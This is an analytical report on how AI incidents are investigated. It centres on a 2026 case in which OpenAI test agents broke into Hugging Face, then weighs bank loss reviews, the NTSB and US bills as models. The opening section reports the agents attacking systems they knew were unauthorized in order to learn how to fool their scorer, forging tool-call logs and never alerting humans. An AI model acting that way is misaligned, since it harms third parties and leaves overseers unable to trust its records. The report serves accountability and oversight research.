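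The investigators also changed the public explanation of the attack. They found that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it, rather than to steal the solutions to the test, as The Decoder and others had reported in July. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of starting the main board. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who got the flag by the wrong route.

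OpenAI had never turned on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Much of the cheating, and most of the motive for attacking another company, came from the agents' mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade them.

The evidence on motive is a little weaker than the headline suggests. Sol analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. It also tagged 89 as wanting a solution or another agent's transcript. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it put about 60% in the scorer group and about 30% in the solutions group. The investigators did not check these labels in detail and consider the two motives hard to separate.

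The investigators found clearer evidence that the agents recognised the limits of the task in their reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some agents hesitated on ethical grounds, and one decided to stay out of the attack, but such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so.

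The falsified records matter most for future reviews. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command or output differed from what had happened. Every case the investigators found was a small test. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The reasoning text suggested that the agents wanted to deceive the scorer and had little interest in deceiving people.

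The true share is probably higher, because Sol missed some known cases when it searched for them. The investigators saw no sign that an agent had managed to rewrite earlier entries in its transcript, and think it unlikely that agents had altered the message board. They couldn't rule out either possibility. Agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems between 13 and 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board only on 20 July.

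Before this incident, a reviewer might reasonably have distrusted an agent's explanation of its conduct but trusted the log of its commands. Reviewers now have to check the log as well, preferably against records on a system the agent could not reach.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

J. B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen objected to the general approach before the investigators had finished their first visit. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), Branch argued that frontier developers largely decide what information reaches outside researchers, and that voluntary practices can't substitute for public governance. Senator Josh Hawley made a more specific criticism in a September letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, complaining of how little OpenAI had disclosed and "allowed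 your partner auditors to investigate".

This charge is well supported. OpenAI agreed to admit these particular outsiders, set the dates, supplied the data and edited the result. The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model to read the evidence.

METR also needs developers to keep inviting it back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their work might discourage developers from admitting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell if a sentence was softened to protect a working relationship, although they can see where OpenAI removed a detail.

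Still, OpenAI did not act as if it wanted to limit outsiders to a favourable sample. When the investigators' test showed that the transcripts were badly incomplete, OpenAI confirmed the problem with a larger test and then supplied most of the missing material. It also extended their access twice. The investigators disclosed the redactions and described in detail what they had been unable to check.

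The public also learned a great deal from the report, which corrected the story about motive, documented how few agents considered raising an alarm, and revealed the falsified records. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* argued that the case was unusually informative because outside researchers could examine it, and called for mandatory outside review of every major failure.

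The report seems trustworthy on the questions the investigators were allowed to ask. The restrictions on scope weakened it more than the redactions did. No outsider examined why OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, whether it had understood by then what the agents were doing with the package service, or whether its fixes would work. An inquiry with more resources but the same seven questions would have left the same gaps.

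A company can also refuse, and only an investigator with compulsory powers could overcome an outright refusal. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, according to Hawley, who chaired it. METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify, and asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

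### Employee-level access at Anthropic

Anthropic also asked METR to investigate attacks by Anthropic's own models on real systems. METR was still investigating in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR does not seem to have published its incident report by early November, although it had by then published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

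Meanwhile, the companies were negotiating a more permanent arrangement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI promised something similar. Negotiations over publication were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites an October Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR published its own proposals on 14 October, including private interviews with staff and openness about limits on access.

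The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

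These terms are much better than the ones METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. The terms for a later METR review of Anthropic's section on automated research fell between the two. The table sets out the main arrangements.

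| Arrangement | What the outsiders could use | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry at OpenAI, August 2026 | Datasets from OpenAI and interviews with staff, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact; it made no redactions |
| Review of Anthropic's automated-research section, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose whether it had, and whether its findings depended on the missing material |
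| Employee-level access at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Internal systems, with exceptions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |

METR's employee-level terms are not yet typical. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, an evaluator conducts a narrow review and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier, though Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights later.

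The November review is modest evidence that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold already. METR's incident report will be the harder test, because a company can tolerate a disagreement about a risk estimate more easily than a finding that its managers ignored a warning.

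An embedded team could make post-incident reviews much faster. The investigators at OpenAI spent much of August working out which data existed and asking for it. People who already know a company's systems could start investigating on the first day, and might have seen the decisions that led to the failure. But they might also grow friendly with the staff whose work they were judging.

Anthropic compared its plan to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this comparison hurts Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access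 to assess AI risks*, though he would still rather have the six than not. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said he was delighted with the announcement and hoped other developers would copy it.

Krell is right about routine oversight, where six people could easily miss something in the volume of material. The objection is weaker after an incident, when the team knows roughly where to look, though three people at OpenAI still struggled with one week of transcripts. The bigger flaw in the bank comparison is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic presumably could end an arrangement it entered voluntarily.

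### Accenture and the White House accord

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, before METR. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide points out that they also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

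A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears to fail this test. Anthropic's published criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably meet those criteria, since it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client. But the managers of the joint business group would still have a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

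Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Paid evaluators may go easy on a client, and nonprofits may be unable to afford enough staff for a large incident. The $400,000 in free credits at OpenAI shows how expensive an investigation can be, even with three investigators. A common fund that all the developers paid into, with someone else choosing the evaluators, would ease both problems. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards yet for evaluators' funding, access or reporting.

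In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge extends the idea to companies that have said much less about admitting outsiders. However, a company could employ an auditor to check its controls once a year without ever admitting an investigator to reconstruct a particular failure.

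The accord is also voluntary. The White House described it as "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal told the hearing on 30 September that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan. A developer would be most tempted to do so after a serious failure, when an outside investigation would be most useful to everyone else.

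## The case for a mandatory review after a set loss

If a US bank fails and costs the federal deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must write a report, called a material loss review, on why the loss happened and how well the regulator supervised the bank. Neither the bank nor its regulator can refuse the review. METR's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic do not guarantee a review when losses reach a set amount.

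### What the law requires

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits, generally up to $250,000, from a fund that banks pay into. When a bank fails, the FDIC normally becomes its receiver. It takes over the bank, pays the insured depositors and recovers what it can by selling the bank's assets.

Congress created the material loss review in 1991, after about 1,000 banks had failed between 1986 and 1990. It was also partway through spending nearly $105 billion of public money on the depositors of failed savings institutions, known as thrifts. Congress wanted regulators to learn from weak supervision of costly failures, according to GAO's *Mandated Studies to Review Costly Bank and Thrift Failures* (1995). (GAO is Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office.)

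The rules are in section 38(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which anyone can read on govinfo, the US government's online library of official documents:

- Author. The inspector general of the federal agency that supervised the bank writes the report. Inspectors general work inside an agency, but their job is to audit it.
- Questions. The report must establish why the bank's problems led to a material loss, review the agency's supervision, and recommend ways to prevent such losses.
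- Deadline. The inspector general has six months from the date when the fund's loss becomes apparent. In practice, GAO explains, the FDIC's finance division sends a letter when it enters a material loss in the accounts, and the date of the letter starts the clock.
- Publication. The agency must release the report to anyone who requests it under freedom of information law. It can withhold trade secrets and customers' names. It can't use the usual exemptions for internal deliberations, bank examination records or other confidential business information about the bank.

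The law's publication rule is much stricter than OpenAI's terms with its outside investigators, but other parts of the law are weaker. The inspector general is part of the agency under review, and section 38(k) doesn't require the agency to adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

### Why the threshold moved

A loss originally triggered a mandatory review only if it exceeded both $25 million and a set percentage of the bank's assets. Once that percentage reached 2%, the loss had to exceed $100 million for a bank with $5 billion in assets. Congress removed the percentage requirement in 2010.

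| Date of the loss | Loss that triggers a review |
|---|---|
| July 1993 to June 1997 | More than $25 million and a percentage of assets that fell in steps from 7% to 3% |
| July 1997 to 2009 | More than $25 million and 2% of assets |
| 2010 and 2011 | More than $200 million |
| 2012 and 2013 | More than $150 million |
| 2014 onwards | More than $50 million, or $75 million for a year at a time if too many banks are failing |

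In 1995, GAO warned that many costly bank failures at once would strain all the inspectors general. An official in the FDIC inspector general's office had told GAO that the office could handle about 14 reviews a year at most.

The 2008 financial crisis caused many bank failures that required material loss reviews. The Treasury Department's Office of Inspector General had none to do for failures between 2003 and 2007, but completed 54 from 2008 to 2012 (Treasury OIG, 2016). It covered only national banks and thrifts, while the inspectors general of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve handled other failed banks.

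The current law suggests that workload was the main reason for the change. To get the temporary $75 million threshold, an inspector general must certify to Congress that more than 30 reviews are likely in the next 12 months and would hinder the office's other oversight. The threshold therefore depended partly on how many reports the staff could write, not only on how serious a failure was. A similar rule for AI would likely run into the same workload problem, because one flawed model can cause many incidents within a few weeks.

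### Enloe State Bank and the smaller losses

When Congress raised the threshold, it also told inspectors general to look briefly at every bank failure with a smaller loss. Twice a year they must report why regulators closed each bank and whether any "unusual circumstances" justify an in-depth review. If they decide against one, they must explain why.

 

The failure of Enloe State Bank in Cooper, Texas, in May 2019 shows what a dollar threshold can miss. The bank had one office and six to eight employees. FDIC OIG's *In-Depth Review of Enloe State Bank, Cooper, Texas* (2020) put the loss at about $21 million, well under the threshold. But the first estimate had been $27.6 million, or 75% of the bank's assets, and many of its loans were irregular.

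The bank's president and a senior vice president had invented more than 100 loans, some to fictitious borrowers and some to real customers who knew nothing about them. The president started in about 2009 and made new fake loans to pay the interest on old ones, so that none appeared overdue. She kept many below $150,000 because she believed examiners didn't look at smaller loans. The fraud cost about $16.8 million.

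Federal and state examiners carried out six full examinations between 2011 and 2019 without catching it. The FDIC was slow to classify the president as a "dominant official", its term for someone with so much control that the board may not restrain them. Examiners also failed to follow up consistently on weak audits or run extra tests on unusual lending. The bank's loans grew by 54% over eight years, compared with 17% at similar banks. The inspector general made eight recommendations, mostly about training examiners. The FDIC agreed with three and partly with five.

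This review was worthwhile, and a rule based only on dollar losses wouldn't have required it. It was also slow, coming out 16 months after the bank closed. The six-month deadline doesn't apply to in-depth reviews.

A similar loss in 2026 did not lead to an in-depth review. The failure of Metropolitan Capital Bank & Trust in Chicago cost the Deposit Insurance Fund about $19.6 million, or 8% of the bank's assets, according to FDIC OIG's *Failed Bank Review*. The inspector general decided against a review partly because failures over the previous five years had cost an average of 23% of assets, according to Reg Report's *Bad loans led to ‘significant’ losses, and capital corrosion* (2026). The office also thought the FDIC's supervision had been effective overall.

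Yet the FDIC had again been slow to identify a dominant official. It applied the label to the bank's chairman and chief executive in April 2025, but the inspector general believed it could have done so as early as 2022, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The size of the loss makes the decision defensible. But after Enloe, the inspector general had asked the FDIC to clarify its criteria for dominant officials, and a repeat of the lapse seems a good reason to look more closely.

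### The First Republic review

First Republic Bank failed on 1 May 2023 and cost the FDIC's deposit insurance fund an estimated $15.6 billion. This was then the second-largest bank failure in US history. The FDIC's inspector general hired an accounting firm, Cotton & Company, to conduct the review, and published *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* (2023) on 28 November, within six months of the final loss estimate.

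First Republic attracted wealthy customers with cheap, long-term mortgages and funded its growth with their low-cost deposits. Many of those deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had a reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank. When interest rates rose in 2022, the old mortgages lost value. By the end of the year, the bank's loans and securities were worth $27.5 billion less than their value in its accounts, while its equity (assets minus debts) was $17.4 billion.

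The immediate cause of First Republic's failure was a panic that began with the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, which itself led to several separate reviews. First Republic lost about $25 billion in deposits that day and about $40 billion the following Monday. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion to stabilize it. On 24 April its quarterly results showed how weak it had become, and a second run caused it to fail.

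The bank had badly underestimated how much it could lose in deposits. In the worst of its five test scenarios, $21.5 billion left within 14 days. The actual net outflow was $103.6 billion. FDIC examiners had judged the tests appropriate in October 2022. They had also accepted the common view that long-time customers who used many of a bank's services would probably stay.

Cotton identified two main missed opportunities in the FDIC's supervision. Examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), both overall and on six separate components:

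- Liquidity, or the bank's ability to meet demands for cash. The FDIC had raised this score from 2 to 1 in 2021. Examiners noticed growing strain in the second half of 2022 but left the score at 1. A manager told Cotton that there had been little urgency, since a move to 2 wouldn't trigger enforcement. Another official admitted that the FDIC tended to save downgrades for its annual report on a bank.
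- Management. This score had been 1 since at least 2018. In 2022, First Republic broke its own limit on interest rate risk for three quarters in a row. Its board twice approved the breach without taking corrective action. Examiners recorded the breaches but neither lowered the score nor sent the board a formal warning.

Cotton accepted that earlier action might not have saved the bank, though it might have reduced the loss. The downgrades might not have done even that, because a score of 2 still means "satisfactory". A formal warning about interest rate risk in mid-2022 would probably have mattered more.

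Cotton's most useful finding was that the rules hadn't required regulators to act on First Republic's losses. US law forces regulators to act as a bank's capital falls, but First Republic counted as well capitalized at every examination, despite the huge fall in the value of its assets. The examiners had applied the capital rules correctly. Cotton recommended that the FDIC consider adding triggers that don't depend on capital.

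That was one of 11 recommendations. Others were to find out why examiners delay downgrades, to consider requiring specific action when a bank breaks its own risk limits, and to look for banks that depositors might see as alike. The FDIC agreed with all 11 and planned to finish by 31 July 2024. Many of them, though, were only to evaluate its guidance and update it "as appropriate", which the agency could do without changing much.

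The FDIC had also reviewed its own supervision of First Republic in a September 2023 report by its chief risk officer. Both reviews attributed the failure mainly to a loss of confidence and a run on deposits. Cotton worked independently but adopted some of the chief risk officer's "matters for further study" as formal recommendations, and the FDIC then set a completion date for them. A mandatory review can therefore build on a self-review and turn suggestions the agency might have dropped into commitments that outsiders can check.

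### Whether the reviews have worked

The inspectors general have been quite good at explaining failures. FDIC OIG (2004) looked back at ten banks whose failures from 1993 to 2003 had cost about $584 million. It blamed poor governance, poor risk management and a lack of diversification, and described four stages that the banks typically went through:

1. Strategy. The bank moved into a risky kind of lending, often under one dominant person.
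2. Growth. Profits looked healthy because the new loans were too recent to have gone bad. Examiners raised concerns, but the bank didn't fully address them.
3. Deterioration. Earnings stalled or fell, and management resisted the examiners.
4. Failure. Loan losses consumed the bank's capital, and the FDIC took enforcement action when it was often too late to help.

The office warned that failing banks often show signs of trouble while they still look financially strong. First Republic had top marks for management 19 years after that warning.

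The crisis of 2008 to 2012 gave the clearest evidence that identifying a problem doesn't prevent its return. Treasury OIG examined 119 failed banks and found many of the risks it had listed in its 2004 summary, including weak boards and overly fast growth. Three-quarters of the banks had too much of their lending in commercial real estate. At many of them, regulators had missed important problems or acted too late or too gently.

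Complaints about supervision continued. Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and Reg Report's *Review of FDIC handling of failed Signature Bank cites missed opportunities* (2023) describes missed downgrades and late supervisory work. FDIC OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) estimated the loss from the failure at $2.4 billion. In February 2026, more than two years after the review, FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* still listed a staffing recommendation as unimplemented.

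Republic First Bank in Philadelphia failed in April 2024, and a dysfunctional board and management made its problems worse, according to Reg Report's *PA bank failure, first of year, came from reclassified debt securities* (2024). FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Republic First Bank* (2024) records that the inspector general's contractor made four recommendations about supervision and that the FDIC accepted three and part of the fourth.

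The reviews cover only banks that failed, so although this record looks poor, they can't show how many banks survived because an examiner had read an earlier report, or how many healthy banks also have a dominant chief executive. Treasury OIG found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had changed its guidance and procedures in response to recommendations. The reviews probably improved supervision somewhat, but they clearly didn't stop the same mistakes from recurring.

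GAO doubted the value of the reviews from the beginning. In the first four, between five and 11 staff went to each failed bank, and in one case six people spent two weeks reading loan files. The inspectors general pulled people off other work to meet the deadline. FDIC investigators were separately examining the same banks to decide whether to sue their managers. GAO thought the limited benefits might not have justified the effort, and suggested letting inspectors general choose how many reviews to do and when.

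GAO also found that individual reports could be too easy on the regulator or have little influence on it. After The Bank of San Diego failed in 1993, the FDIC's inspector general concluded that the FDIC had properly identified and addressed the bank's problems. GAO checked the files and disagreed. The FDIC had accepted a promise from the bank's board to consider limiting its property lending, then took no forceful action for two years while that lending kept growing. In another case, the Federal Reserve's inspector general argued that following an existing policy would have cut a bank's loss from $43 million to about $1.6 million. The Federal Reserve's board replied that the policy didn't apply.

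In 1996 Congress accepted part of GAO's advice by ending the requirement for GAO to check the reviews every year, but it kept the reviews themselves mandatory. Keeping them mandatory was probably right, because an inspector general with complete discretion could skip the failures that most embarrassed the agency, which are the ones the public most needs a report on. But dropping the annual check removed a useful safeguard, given what GAO had found about The Bank of San Diego.

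### Which conditions hold for AI

None of these banking documents discusses AI. Some critics of the AI companies have called for mandatory outside review of major failures, as the Common Dreams article did after the Hugging Face attack. The comparison below, including the choice of five conditions, is an inference from how the banking law works, not a proposal by GAO or the inspectors general.

1. A loss counted in dollars. The FDIC has to estimate what a failed bank will cost, so the trigger uses a figure that already exists. Some AI incidents have measurable costs, such as rebuilding a deleted database. Nobody has the job of adding them up, and a near miss may have none. This condition holds only occasionally.
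2. A fund that bears the loss. The deposit insurance fund gives the government a direct financial reason to investigate. No equivalent fund pays for harm from AI. The developer, its customers and outsiders such as Hugging Face each bear their own costs, and may prefer to keep quiet about them. This condition doesn't hold.
3. A definite moment of failure. A regulator closes a bank on a particular day. A frontier developer normally stays in business after an incident, and the incident may have no clear end, as at OpenAI in July 2026. A reviewer could use the date of discovery or disclosure, but the developer has some control over both. This condition holds only for sudden, visible incidents.
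4. Records that pass to a receiver. The FDIC takes control of a failed bank's files, and the managers can no longer decide who sees them. An AI developer keeps its transcripts, models and internal messages, so outsiders have to ask for them, as the investigators at OpenAI did. This condition doesn't hold.
5. An identifiable primary supervisor. Each US bank has one main federal supervisor, even if a state agency also oversees it, so the law can say which inspector general must report. No single authority has that role for a frontier developer. This condition doesn't hold either.

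Legislators could supply some of what is missing. They could charge developers a levy to create a fund, require them to preserve records after an incident, give an investigator the power to demand those records, and name a primary supervisor. Putting a dollar value on an AI failure would be much harder, and a fund would not help with harm that nobody can measure.

A supervisor would matter even more than a receiver. Cotton relied mainly on supervisory records, bank documents and other information from the FDIC. Examiners had monitored First Republic continuously for years and had obtained the minutes in which its directors approved the breaches of their own limits. If an AI law required a report but no regular examinations, the investigator would have far less evidence and little supervision to assess.

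Six months is a reasonable time to review a bank that has closed, but an AI developer may replace or deactivate a model well before then, as OpenAI did with its research model after the Hugging Face attack. An AI version of the review would need an order within days to preserve the model, and probably a short preliminary report.

The rule for smaller losses is the easiest part to transfer because it doesn't depend on an exact figure. An official would look briefly at every reported incident and either order a full review or publicly explain why one wasn't necessary. The agents' posts on the German-language wiki did no obvious financial damage, but under this rule an official who learned of them would still have had to explain any decision not to order a full review.

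## The case for a standing public investigation board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is responsible for investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, and it also investigates serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It doesn't regulate any of these industries. Its investigators, legal powers and budget are in place before an accident happens, so nobody has to negotiate access or wait for an estimate of the loss. Some lawyers who work on AI policy want Congress to create a similar board for AI.

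### How the NTSB works

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 within the Department of Transportation. It made the board fully independent in 1975 because investigators could hardly criticise the department's regulators freely while working for the department. The president nominates the five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board has about 400 staff.

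On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived, and eight had minor injuries. The NTSB's investigation went through the usual stages:

1. Evidence. The NTSB can enter an accident site, inspect and copy records, and subpoena documents and witnesses. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without putting the bolts back. Boeing had no record of who did the work, and it had recorded over the security video.
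2. Participation. The NTSB lets companies and unions join an investigation as "parties" and lend it their engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers, has a right to take part. Insurers and people representing claimants can't. Boeing was a party, and in June 2024 it gave reporters unpublished details. The NTSB let it keep that status but stopped sharing its information with the company and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing.
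3. Probable cause. Parties can propose findings, but NTSB staff draft the report and the members vote on it. In June 2025 they found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. They listed the FAA's ineffective supervision of Boeing as a contributing factor.
4. Recommendations. The NTSB can't fine anyone or order any change. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt it, and must give reasons for a refusal.

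Federal law also prevents anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Litigants can use the investigators' factual reports, so an injured passenger can cite one to show that the bolts were missing but has to make their own argument about who was at fault.

A rule based on deaths would have missed this accident, and a rule based on dollar losses might have too. The NTSB still produced a full report on the accident, covering both cause and supervision, although that took 17 months.

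The party system is the weakest part of this design. *Safety in the Skies* (RAND, 1999) warned that parties who expect to be sued have a conflict of interest, and recommended that the NTSB make more use of outside experts. The problem would be worse for an AI board, because far more people understand how a Boeing 737 works than how a particular developer trained its latest model.

### The chemical and cyber boards

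Two other US boards copied the NTSB, with less money in one case and less power in the other.

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, and it began work in 1998. Like the NTSB, it can subpoena evidence but can't issue fines. Its best-known report concerns the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The board blamed cost-cutting and a poor safety culture at BP, and criticised OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, for doing too few thorough inspections of such plants.

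The Chemical Safety Board has only a few dozen staff and a budget of roughly $14 million a year. It finished its report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2016, partly because the rig's owner, Transocean, fought its subpoenas until an appeals court ruled for the board in 2014. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed closing the board, arguing that it duplicated the work of regulators. But the board's Texas City report had faulted one of those regulators.

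The Cyber Safety Review Board is closer to what an AI board would look like. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with a part-time membership of officials and private security experts. Its third review, published in April 2024, examined how, in mid-2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

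The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the credentials that open an account. The State Department noticed the intrusion first and told Microsoft. The board concluded that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had made the attack possible and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud providers and the government.

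The board's investigation also led Microsoft to correct its own account. In September 2023, the company had published a theory that the key leaked through a file saved after a software crash. Microsoft later realised it had no evidence of such a file containing the key, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board published its report the following month, and in May Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. In June, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

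The Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Microsoft is the best evidence that an NTSB-style review can work for software. But the board couldn't compel anyone to give it evidence, and the review worked because Microsoft cooperated. In 2023, DHS asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress didn't. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the members by memo while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US phone companies. The government had not replaced the board by July 2026.

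The NTSB has lasted almost 60 years, largely because only Congress can abolish it. If an AI board were created by executive order, a president could easily abolish it during its first politically awkward investigation.

### What an AI board would add

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued for an AI investigation board in the Guardian in September 2026. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes their argument at length. They pointed out that after the attack on Hugging Face, no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

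No state AI law, including California's reporting law, creates an investigator who can demand records or enter premises after an incident.

State officials have some power under more general laws. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August. But a state attorney general normally looks for a breach of the law, and may end the case with a settlement that explains very little. If no law covers the conduct, there may be no case.

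Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body with these features:

- It could compel documents and testimony, and would have the staff to examine the AI systems involved.
- It could bring in outside experts such as METR.
- It would open an investigation only on a clear trigger, and the investigation would stay within the incident.
- The law would protect certain confidential information.
- One agency would take the lead, so that several did not investigate the same event at once.

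They also note that aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records. The same duty for AI would have helped in July 2026, because the outside investigators could never run the main model behind the attack. A board could have ordered OpenAI to keep a working copy of it under guard. The board could also have asked why the company approved the restart of the tests on 7 July.

Limiting each investigation to one incident is the most doubtful item on this list. Developers would want the limit because it stops a board from using a small mishap to search a whole company. But a similar limit kept the agents' posts on the German-language wiki out of METR's inquiry at OpenAI. A better rule would let investigators examine other events that involved the same model or the same failed safeguard.

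Several groups have asked for something similar without proposing a permanent board. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders urged the Trump administration to open an independent investigation with help from outside auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. The Office of Rep. Casar released a letter to OpenAI complaining that "hand-picked investigators" had received only six days of supervised access. Ten House members from both parties wrote to congressional leaders on 15 September that Congress couldn't rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

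### The bills before Congress

Three bills from 2026 have received much of the attention, and none of them would create a standing investigator.

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on 23 July. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which includes losing control of a model even if nobody is harmed. Larger developers would also need independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
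- The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) came from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on the same day. Companies would have to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would report covered incidents to DHS within 15 days. DHS could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
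- The Stop Rogue AI Act came from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, in September. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, would write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and shutting off AI agents on an organisation's network, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. The sponsors' account of the bill includes no duty to review an incident.

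The attack on Hugging Face prompted much of the interest in these bills, so it is a good test of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report that its agents had escaped their test environment. But the bill as introduced doesn't give officials the power to subpoena documents or interview staff, and it leaves most of what a report must contain to later regulations. Officials would learn of an incident quickly but depend on the developer to explain it.

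The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to third parties. The attack began in a structured test, and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model. Excluding tests is a serious flaw, because the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July also began in tests. The Stop Rogue AI Act might have helped Hugging Face notice the intruders, but nobody would have had to investigate OpenAI.

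All three bills were still pending at the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January. Any bill that fails to pass by then has to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

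The FRONTIER Act may not survive in its original form. As first written, it would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revision that would keep more protective state laws and expand incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

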